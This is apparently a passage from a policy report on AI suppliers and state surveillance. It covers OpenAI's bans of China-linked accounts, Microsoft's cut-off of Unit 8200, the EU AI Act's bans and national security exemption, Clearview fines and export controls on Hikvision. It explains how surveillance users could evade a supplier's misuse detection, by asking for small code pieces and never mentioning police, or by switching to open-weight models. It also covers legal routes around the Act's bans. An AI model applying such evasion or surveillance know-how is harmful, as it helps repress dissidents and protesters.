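OpenAI's cases involve much smaller customers. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that the company banned that February. The users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a tool that would read social media, find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They also had it proofread claims that the findings had gone to embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

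One account used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code most often specified Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, for the analysis. So the ban deprived the operators of ChatGPT's help with editing and programming, but they could still run the tool with Llama 3.1. OpenAI does not know whether anyone used the tool.

OpenAI has since reported similar cases. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs. In *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), users who mostly produced political cartoons and comments also asked for a system to monitor "key persons" online. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it.

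OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most informative case. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. The user's other reports described 300 operators in one province and experiments there with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models. They also listed more than a hundred tactics against dissidents and other critics, and described a fake obituary for a living dissident.

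| OpenAI's report | What the users wanted | What OpenAI says linked them to China or its government | Known effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Pitches and debugging for a tool to find protests | Prompts in Chinese, during Chinese office hours | None on the tool's own model |
| October 2025 | Plans for monitoring social media and Uyghurs' travel | Prompts that mentioned government clients or police records | Unknown |
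| February 2026 | A smear campaign, and edited reports on harassing dissidents | Status reports that matched posts online | Unknown, but the smear campaign had already gone ahead without ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Comments, cartoons and a design for monitoring "key persons" | Prompts in Chinese that used public security terms | Unknown |

OpenAI does not explain in these reports what first drew its attention to the accounts. The table shows how the company later worked out who the users were.

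The campaign against Takaichi failed, but not because ChatGPT refused to help. The police could write propaganda without OpenAI, though they still needed social media platforms to reach Japanese voters. The user complained in a report that platforms had taken down nearly 200 of the operation's accounts within days, and the posts OpenAI could find had almost no audience.

### How a supplier finds out

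To catch a customer using AI for surveillance, a supplier must have evidence of that use, look at it, recognise what it means and connect it to a person or organisation. OpenAI can do all of this with ChatGPT because the conversations take place on its own systems. The users also revealed a lot about their work. In the February 2025 case, one account had ChatGPT write what looked like a year-end performance review, which claimed credit for phishing emails sent on behalf of clients in China.

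A more discreet official would ask for a few lines of code at a time and never mention the police. ChatGPT might well help, as it did with many of Hussain and Vincent's plain surveillance requests. An investigator reading the exchange would see ordinary programming. OpenAI says its October 2025 cases look like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it, and calls them a limited snapshot. The bans are therefore poor evidence of how much surveillance work the company misses.

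Microsoft restricts itself much more. Smith told employees that it does not read customers' content in this type of investigation, because privacy is a fundamental right. In this case the rule protected an intelligence unit that was allegedly recording the calls of a whole population, but it also protects a hospital's records and a human rights group's email. If Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever somebody made a serious allegation, some governments would soon make such allegations to have human rights groups' files opened.

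Business records are a reasonable compromise because they let Microsoft see who a customer is, how much storage it buys and which AI services it uses, without opening a file. When an intelligence agency buys thousands of terabytes of storage abroad, along with AI services such as translation, the supplier should ask about the purchase. The ministry might lie, but Microsoft could then act on the false statement. In its final summary, Microsoft promises closer checks before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews as the work changes.

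These methods stop working when the system runs on the customer's own servers or, like Claude Gov, on an isolated government network. Developers of open-weight models can see even less of how their models are used. Meta has licence terms for Llama, but it receives no signal when somebody runs a copy at home or in a police station.

That leaves people who know about the surveillance and are willing to talk. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not obtain. Some of those sources came from Israeli intelligence. They were willing to speak because intelligence officers in Israel can talk to reporters with a fair chance of staying anonymous. A police officer in Xinjiang who did the same would take a far greater risk, and no local newspaper would print the story.

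Microsoft's own staff could have reported the problem earlier, and the company has since added an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. It is also reviewing how it manages security clearances in some countries. An engineer with a foreign clearance may know what a ministry is doing but be forbidden to tell a manager in the United States. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites *Guardian* reporting that investigators looked into whether Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military. It also notes that Microsoft's summary omits the departures from the Israeli office.

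### Where the customer goes next

Unit 8200 had about six weeks between the newspaper report and the cut-off. It seems to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to the *Irish Examiner*. Copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week even at 100 gigabits per second, so the unit either had a very fast connection or had less to move. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the *Guardian*'s questions, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the data went.

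*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said they had expected the move, backed up the data, and suffered no damage to their operations. Officials would probably say this whether or not it was true, but no public evidence contradicts them.

Amazon would have been a safer choice for the unit because of Project Nimbus, a contract under which Amazon and Google have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. Leaked finance ministry documents, described in an investigation republished by The Wire, reportedly show that the two companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service. Google, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Both statements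 could be true if the terms apply but Google has given up the power to cut Israel off for breaking them. A deployer that expects a dispute can use such a contract to remove a supplier's right to refuse before the dispute begins.

Users banned from ChatGPT can most easily replace it with an open-weight model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, so a customer who loses access to a closed model can download a somewhat weaker replacement that no supplier can take away.

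Much surveillance can be done with models far less capable than the best available. The code in the February 2025 case named a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, which runs on a good laptop. Meta had released it about seven months earlier, and it was never close to the best. Language models can easily tell whether a post mentions a demonstration. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company increasingly finds that the groups it bans were already using several models, so they may already have a replacement.

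### What a cut-off still costs

Switching services is still a nuisance. Copying the recordings is the simple part, but Unit 8200 also has to rebuild whatever it used to search and analyse them on another company's services. Microsoft's engineers had worked with the unit daily on the original design. Anyone who replaces ChatGPT with a large open-weight model has to buy or rent expensive chips and hire people to keep it running. That might deter a small-town police chief but not a national intelligence agency.

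Storage on this scale is harder to replace than a chatbot. Unit 8200 stored the calls of tens of thousands of people before it used Azure, and of millions afterwards. If every cloud company had refused, the archive might have been about a hundred times smaller, at least for a while. But one source told +972 Magazine that the unit could have bought its own servers for significantly less than it paid to use Microsoft's. A joint refusal would probably have delayed a rich state by some months, though it might stop a poor one altogether.

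Publicly exposing a customer's abuse hinders it in ways that quietly closing the account would not. Palestinians now know that the army may be keeping their calls, and can be more careful on the phone. The dissidents whom Chinese police harassed can show others that the fake obituary was part of a campaign. The details OpenAI published, including rare hashtags, also help social media companies find the remaining accounts.

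The customer also comes to depend less on that supplier. Globes cites estimates that Israeli defence units have moved a significant part of their cloud systems from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026, reportedly on a smaller scale. This is expensive for Microsoft, which in 2023 expected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years from Unit 8200 alone. The Pentagon tried to shut Anthropic out of its home market, which Israel could not do to Microsoft.

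Berger argues that technology companies are an important check on state surveillance, because courts tend to defer to security agencies and the agencies have strong reasons to collect more, especially after a failure like that of 7 October 2023. But he warns that if cut-offs become common, agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, particularly foreign ones, so a supplier may be able to cut off each customer only once. Berger also asks where Microsoft would draw the line, since a government can use Word, Excel and Windows for surveillance too. The ministry still has Office licences, so an officer can write up an intercepted call in Word.

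### Google's withdrawn pledge

A supplier can also change its own rules. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees protested, and in June 2018 Google published AI principles saying it would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google's Maven contract ended in 2019, but Hussain and Vincent note that the programme continued without Google. Palantir later built the Maven system that American forces used against Iran.

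Google was still citing its promise in 2024, when a reporter asked how its work under Nimbus fitted with sales to Israeli arms makers. A spokesperson quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. On 4 February 2025, the company removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. It may still turn down some of the same work under these principles, but it now decides case by case.

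Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and the company did not need anyone's permission to drop it. Employees who had joined because of the pledge could complain or resign. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance looks sturdier because it is in the terms of service, which customers agree to. Microsoft and the ministry could still remove the ban without asking the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, because those people are not parties to the contract.

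## The EU AI Act: banned uses and the national security exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law, so a supplier cannot drop it like a pledge or renegotiate it like a contract. It applies in all 27 member states and binds both companies and public authorities, including police forces and ministries.

Much of the Act gives legal force to risk management like that in NIST's framework, but Article 5 bans some uses outright. The newest bans show most clearly how a law can address the deployer's purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, prohibits AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. A deployer breaks these bans only by using a system "for the purpose of" producing such material. Tricking a well-protected image generator into making a nude image of a neighbour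 without their consent is therefore illegal, even though the bans allow someone to draw landscapes with a poorly protected one. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

The older bans, in force since 2 February 2025, include no general rule against using AI to punish peaceful dissent. Anyone who wants to protect the marchers has to show that a narrower ban applies to them.

### What Article 5 bans

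Six of the older bans matter most for repression.

| Ban | What makes a use illegal | What stays outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people over time on behaviour or personality, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Proportionate treatment in a related setting |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime |
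| Face scraping | Building or expanding a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Databases of passport or police photographs |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and police interviews |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from a person's body | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
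| Live identification | Police use in public places | Three purposes, with prior approval |

The social scoring ban would cover the "Civic Responsibility Score" that DeepSeek designed in Hall's test if a government used it to deny protesters a flat or a university place. The ban is harder to apply to a fine for marching, because the penalty and the conduct belong to the same setting. A marcher would have to rely on the other condition that WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) describes, which is that the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate. The government would reply that a modest fine for breaking a public order law is justified and proportionate.

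The most important word in the crime prediction ban is "solely". Xinjiang's police platform flagged people who avoided using their front doors, and a European force that predicted crime this way would probably break the law. But if an officer starts with one verifiable fact linking a person to a crime, the officer may use software to support the assessment. This exception is sensible for detectives, but it also gives a force that wants to keep its prediction software a reason to find one such fact about each person.

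The scraping ban applies regardless of purpose, so a company can't defend itself by saying that its database is used to catch murderers. It targets businesses like Clearview AI. A state has less need to scrape, because it already holds a photograph of nearly every adult.

The EU AI Act leaves emotion recognition legal in the settings where a repressive state would most want to use it. Employers may not use the software to monitor workers' emotions, but this ban does not stop police from using it to judge whether a detainee looks guilty. Police in Xinjiang have treated facial expressions as signs of guilt.

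The ban on biometric categorisation covers sale as well as use, and it seems clearly to apply to cameras that pick out Uyghurs, except that the text published by Prighter exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The exemption is minor if courts read those words as covering only the sorting of police image files, but a broad reading would let police categorise people in ways that are banned for everyone else.

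The ban on live identification covers only the use of these systems. As WilmerHale points out, companies may still sell them, since some uses remain lawful. An EU supplier that sells one to a foreign police force does not break this ban, however that force uses it.

### Live face recognition at a march

The Act forbids police from using cameras above a march of 10,000 people to identify everyone who passes. Police may identify people live in public only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The third, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, is to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and marching is not a listed crime.

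The police might then say that they expect an armed robber in the crowd. They can use live identification only if national law allows it for that purpose, because the Act lets each country decide whether to permit it at all. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and then get approval from a judge or an independent authority. They must also limit the search in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the judge refuses they must stop and delete the results. They can't make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. Afterwards they must notify the AI regulator and the data protection regulator.

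These strict rules make it hard for a police force to use the cameras if it admits it wants to punish marchers, but easier if it lies about its purpose. The cameras have to scan all 10,000 faces to find one robber, and the judge who approves the search sees only the application. The list of crimes also includes sabotage, so if activists had once blocked a railway, a hostile prosecutor could charge the organisers with sabotage and ask for cameras at their next march. The judge would have to decide whether the charge was serious, which protects the marchers only if the judge is independent.

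### Waiting until the next day

The police can avoid the ban more easily by waiting. The Act treats identification as live if it happens without significant delay, and it includes short delays to prevent evasion. But if the police record the march and run the software a week later, they are using "post-remote" identification, which the Act classifies as high-risk but does not ban.

Under Article 26, police searching footage for a particular suspect need approval from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They may never run untargeted searches with no link to a criminal offence, a threat of one or a missing person. This protects marchers if the march is legal, but if the government has made attendance an offence, the police can claim that the link exists. A defence lawyer could answer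 that a petty offence punished by a fine is not a criminal one, and the courts would have to settle it.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's July amendment moved most duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and many national regulators were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. Systems already on the market by then have longer, and those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. This grace period applies to the model rather than to each unit, so a police force could buy a system in 2029 under the old rules if the supplier had sold the first one before December 2027 and had not changed the design. Components of the EU's own large databases, including those for visas and asylum, have until the end of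 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

A 2016 EU directive already bars police from processing biometric data unless it is strictly necessary, but it has no specific rule against searching a whole crowd.

### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Once the duties apply, every deployer of a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee it, watch for risks, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A ministry that wanted to fine marchers could do all of this without giving up that aim. Most of these steps would improve its system, as would following most of NIST's subcategories.

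Article 27 goes further and requires a public authority to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how and how often the authority will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they may suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

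The assessment covers much of the same ground as NIST's MAP function and the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, but the deployer must send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The ministry can begin without the regulator's approval. However, the regulator can order changes even to a system that meets every requirement if it finds that the system endangers fundamental rights. It would have good reason to do so if the ministry honestly reported that the police will fine 9,500 people for marching.

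The public would probably not see the assessment. Police register their high-risk systems in a closed part of the EU database, which only the European Commission and certain regulators can read. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for documents. Under the July amendment, they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the deployer if necessary. This is convenient, but an unhelpful regulator could obstruct a request. The bodies keep any power they already had to ask the deployer directly.

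### The exclusion for national security

The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), regardless of who uses them. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as intelligence agencies, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that it applies to the Article 5 bans too.

The exemption has a constitutional basis, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, add that international law is better suited to regulating weapons. That argument is reasonable for missiles but much weaker when a domestic intelligence service watches a crowd in its own capital.

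Suppose the interior minister now says that foreign agents are behind the march and gives the cameras to the domestic intelligence service.

| | Police, live | Police, from footage | National security only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming every marcher | Banned | Illegal unless linked to an offence | Outside the Act |
| Approval | Judge or independent authority | Judicial or administrative authority, for targeted searches | None under the Act |
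| Reporting | Two regulators after each use | Annual reports to the same regulators | None under the Act |
| Start date | February 2025 | December 2027, or August 2030 for older systems | Does not apply |

The cameras, software and marchers are the same in every column. The Act does not require anyone to certify that a purpose really is national security, so the government makes the first decision, possibly in secret.

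A court can overrule it later. The word "exclusively" helps, because under the recitals a system also used for law enforcement falls back under the Act. If the intelligence service passed the names to the police, who then sent out fines, a marcher's lawyer could argue that the purpose was never only national security. The EU's Court of Justice has also defined national security fairly narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telephone and internet records, it described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state from threats such as terrorism, and distinguished this from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones. A peaceful march would not normally count as a threat to national security.

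Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the exclusion contradicts the court's earlier decisions and that a future ruling might narrow it. It also warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. Until a ruling narrows the exclusion, a government that interprets national security too broadly runs little risk, because protesters can't challenge the surveillance in court if they don't know that the intelligence service ran the cameras.

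### Hungary and Budapest Pride

The first serious test of the bans came in March 2025, six weeks after they began to apply, when Hungary allowed its police to use face recognition to fine people at banned Pride events. The fines could reach 200,000 forints, about €500. The government justified this as child protection and did not need to mention national security.

Digital rights groups argued that the law broke Article 5, because police could match images against the state's database quickly enough for the identification to count as live. If it was live, it was illegal, because the offence carried a €500 fine and Article 5 allows live identification of suspects only for crimes punishable by four years or more in prison. If police matched the images later, the live ban did not apply, and the Article 26 rule on recorded footage would not take effect for more than a year, even before the EU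 postponed it.

The European Commission, which can take a member state to court for breaking EU law, said it was assessing the Hungarian law. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, publicly urged Hungary to let Budapest Pride go ahead. The Commission announced no case under the AI Act before the march on 28 June. Fines for breaking Article 5 became available only on 2 August, too late to apply to the march.

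The marchers still had a legal remedy. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, people could already rely on the bans in national courts and ask for an injunction. The marchers would have had to ask Hungarian judges for one and prove how fast the police software worked.

The mayor of Budapest declared the march a municipal event, the organisers estimated that up to 200,000 people came, and in July the police said they would not pursue the participants. The size of the crowd is a more plausible explanation for their protection than Article 5. A government can punish 500 marchers quietly, but fining 200,000 people a year before an election would hurt its chances of winning.

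The Commission sued Hungary in 2022 over the child protection law behind the later ban, and the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 2026. That case was about discrimination and free expression, not cameras. It took more than three years, and parliament changed the law only after voters had removed the government.

### Enforcement and the Clearview fines

Other bans have had little more enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans began to apply, reports that no authority had announced any action under them. Enforcement powers are split among regulators, sometimes several in one country. The lack of announced action may partly reflect a slow start, since the power to fine was then only about six months old. Some companies may also have dropped illegal products without being told to, a success that enforcement records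 would not show.

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far regulators may fine its own public bodies, and could exempt its police entirely. Even if it didn't, a fine would move money from one public account to another, so an order to stop the banned use would matter more.

European regulators have been far more active under data protection law, but the Clearview AI case shows the limits of fining a company with no assets within reach. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because the company ignored its order. The fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that any of these countries has collected any of it. Clearview says it has no offices or customers in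 the EU and that EU law does not apply to it.

Britain's data regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, reasoning that the company's clients were foreign police and security agencies, whose work lay outside British data protection law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and revived the case. If the 2023 decision had stood, a private company could have gained its customers' exemption by selling only to governments.

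The AI Act's scraping ban may be even harder to apply to Clearview than data protection law is. The ban applies when a company sells or uses a system in the EU, or when someone uses the system's results there. An American police officer who uses Clearview to identify a Belgian tourist in Ohio probably does none of these things.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the software without authorisation. The police could not claim to be outside the jurisdiction of a regulator in their own state.

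### The Council of Europe convention and the American rules

Other rules for governments' own use of AI have similar exclusions and weaker remedies. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must consider whether some uses need a ban, but the convention does not ban any. It excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law. Countries that join review one another's reports, but the convention has no court and no fines.

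In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing the Biden-era rules for federal agencies. Agencies had a year to test "high-impact" systems, assess their effects, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. High-impact systems are those whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that could not comply was supposed to stop using the system.

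The memorandum does not cover national security systems or state and local police. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary, which reporters and members of Congress can use to question the agency. But the officer, the agency and the budget office all answer to the same president. The president can also replace the memorandum, as happened to the previous one.

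These rules would have made little difference in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Much of the Pentagon's work on classified networks counts as national security, which the Act exempts, so limits on how the AI was used had to come mainly from the contract.

### Counting governments' own harmful uses

For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in 135 countries to look for credible public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025 of harmful government use of AI. A review team checked each case. They found evidence in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

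The researchers used seven categories, based partly on the EU AI Act's bans: biometric surveillance, misuse in criminal justice, social scoring, cyberattacks, disinformation, AI in weapons or armed conflict, and discriminatory public services. The Act exempts uses for war or national security, but the index can count them.

The 35 countries include China, Belarus and Myanmar, but also Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Six of the 21 EU members in the index are on the list, a slightly higher share than among the other countries. Much of the study period came before the bans applied, so these figures are not evidence that the Act has failed. Adams and colleagues also warn that harmful use is easier to find where journalists and campaigners can work freely. Hungary is not on the list. It adopted its law permitting surveillance during the study period, but the law is not itself a documented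 use.

The number 35 is therefore best read as a minimum. It is also a poor measure of scale, because researchers could record only one case per category in each country. A city's trial of face recognition and the surveillance of an entire region would each count as one case.

The penalty in the rankings is mild. Under the scoring method in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), one documented kind of harmful use lowers a country's score by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%. A country with good policies and a score of 60 would still have 54 after four kinds of harmful use by its government were documented. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well. Separately, a law or policy with a defence and security exemption loses a tenth of its points, which is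 a lenient deduction if the exemption covers the uses people most need protection from.

### Can a state police itself?

The exclusions support the objection that governments wrote all these laws and will not enforce them against themselves. In the final negotiations over the AI Act, governments that were willing to ban live face recognition for ordinary policing insisted that the ban should not apply to their security services.

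But some state institutions do restrain others. The Swedish regulator fined the Swedish police. In 2020 an English appeal court ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose who to look for. The force later resumed under tighter rules, which disappoints people who want no cameras at all. Still, a force that must explain its watchlist to a judge will find it harder to put every protester on it.

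Such checks require evidence as well as independent judges and regulators. Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries require public disclosure of the algorithmic systems that government uses. Without disclosure, courts depend on leaks and on people who happen to learn that one of these systems led the police to them.

International courts can help when national courts don't. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man fined 20,000 roubles by a Russian court after he travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of his protest online and apparently used face recognition, first to identify him and then to catch him on the metro. The European court held that his treatment violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Its reasoning applies to intelligence agencies as well as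 police, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. However, Russia had already left the convention system, and Moscow kept its cameras after the ruling.

Other states have the best chance when the offending government depends on them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from the EU funds it owed the country. The Commission could eventually have enforced a judgment on face recognition the same way, if it had brought a case and won. It makes no payments to Clearview or Russia, so it can't use this method against them.

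## Export controls: rules that presume a buyer may intend harm

A government can forbid its own companies to supply the police in Xinjiang, whom European regulators cannot fine. Export controls are laws that require companies to get permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many controlled items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

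A company that follows NIST's framework asks what could go wrong with its system, while an official deciding on an export asks who will have the system and what they will do with it. If the police in the marchers example ordered System B from abroad, the official would not consider their own risk tolerance and could count the system's 95% accuracy against the sale.

The end user is the organisation that will use the item, as opposed to a dealer or shipping agent. A licence is the government's permission for an export, often to one named end user. An entity listing puts an organisation on a public list, so that companies need a licence to send it items they could otherwise ship freely. A catch-all control requires a licence for items that are on no control list if the buyer is likely to use them in a prohibited way.

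### The listing of October 2019

In October 2019 the US government added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List over repression in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies, including the regional public security bureau and a police college. The other eight were companies, among them Hikvision, Dahua, and the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) links all 28 to arbitrary mass detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It describes the police bodies as engaging in activities contrary to US foreign policy, and the companies as enabling those activities.

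A committee of officials from several departments, chaired by Commerce, makes these decisions. It needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation has been involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It does not have to prove that anyone intended an abuse. Hikvision's hired reviewer found no such intention, but that would not be enough to remove the company from the list. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

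Since the listing, nobody may send the 28 organisations any item covered by US export rules without a licence. The bureau refuses licences by default, except for a few items such as those that protect against chemical agents. The rules apply to an item wherever it is, so they also bind foreign companies that resell American goods. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) warned that universities should also take care. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime within days, according to WorldECR (2019).

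The listing left much unrestricted. Americans could still buy Hikvision's cameras, and Hikvision could still sell cameras to the police. The rules generally did not cover foreign products with little American content. The list named Xinjiang's police but not those of other Chinese provinces. The listing did not require anyone to stop using equipment already installed.

### Hikvision's business since 2019

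Hikvision's revenue grew by about 60% while the company was on the list. It was about RMB 58 billion in 2019, and Hikvision (2026) reports RMB 92.51 billion for 2025, with a net profit of RMB 14.20 billion.

Hikvision might have grown faster without the listing. Its revenue rose by about 16% in 2019, but only 3.5% in 2024 and 0.01% in 2025, before growth recovered to nearly 12% in the first quarter of 2026. Profit has grown much less than revenue since 2019, and Quartr's *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (002415) Q1 2026 earnings summary* shows that it fell 15.1% in 2024 before recovering. But China's property slump and the debts of its local governments also hurt companies that sell cameras there, and the accounts don't separate these effects from the listing's.

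Foreign customers still buy from Hikvision. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that the company had "more actively expanded its security business overseas". In 2025, Hikvision earned RMB 27.22 billion from its main business abroad, or 29.42% of its revenue.

In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, but the company still raised about $740 million in Hong Kong later that month.

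Hikvision is now losing the American market, but mainly because of rules other than export controls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for sale in the US, stopped authorising new Hikvision models in 2022. In March 2026 it proposed to ban further imports of models it had already approved, according to Hikvision's *Important Notice to Our Partners*. The FCC then adopted a prohibition (FCC, 2026). On 2 December, Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would stop supplying surveillance cameras to the US market. Hikvision's court challenge to an earlier FCC order was still pending in June.

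These rules protect Americans from Chinese spying rather than Uyghurs from the police. Canada also cited national security when it ordered Hikvision's local subsidiary to close, according to TRT World.

Losing the US market won't cost Hikvision much. GMT8 Press' *U.S. Conducts Broad Removal of Millions of Chinese Electronic Products* cites the company's earlier statement that the US provides less than 3% of its overseas revenue. Based on 2025 figures, that is at most about RMB 0.8 billion, or roughly three days of Hikvision's total revenue.

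### What changed in Xinjiang

The October 2019 listing came too late to prevent the worst of the repression, because police in Xinjiang had already bought and used the cameras and software. They began the mass detentions in late 2016. In one week of 2017, the region's data platform, the IJOP, flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them.

In December 2019 a regional official announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Researchers found that the authorities had moved many detainees to ordinary prisons. It is hard to credit the Entity List with the closure of the camps, because Chinese officials had many other reasons to act, including bad publicity and having already detained most of the people they wanted to.

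There is better evidence that the listing disrupted supply. An Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), reports that the flow of American technology to Chinese surveillance slowed considerably from 2019. Until the sanctions, Nvidia and Intel had been helping China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras. Chinese companies have since built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it, but procurement records show that Nvidia and Intel chips are still critical to Chinese policing.

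Nobody seems to have measured how much surveillance Xinjiang would have had without the listing. Hikvision was reportedly leaving its contracts there by the end of 2024, five years after the listing and possibly in part because of it. The cameras stayed, and a former civil servant from the region told Kang that every city in China was copying the Xinjiang model.

### American technology in Chinese policing

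The AP's investigation is more useful for the years before 2019, when export controls barely restricted this trade. Kang drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails, classified government blueprints and interviews with more than 100 people, and concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state.

The clearest example is the software behind the IJOP. In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program that helps police find connections between people. IBM licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell i2 to Chinese police. Landasoft then wrote its own version and in 2015 signed contracts with the police in Xinjiang. A Landasoft manager wrote in an email that "the platform is developed based on i2." Because Landasoft had its own version, IBM had no sale to refuse by the time the software was flagging people for detention.

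IBM told the AP that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record that anyone sold i2 to Xinjiang's public security bureau. It said any abuse of its older systems was "entirely outside of IBM's control". That is probably true now, though IBM had more control when it chose Landasoft as a dealer.

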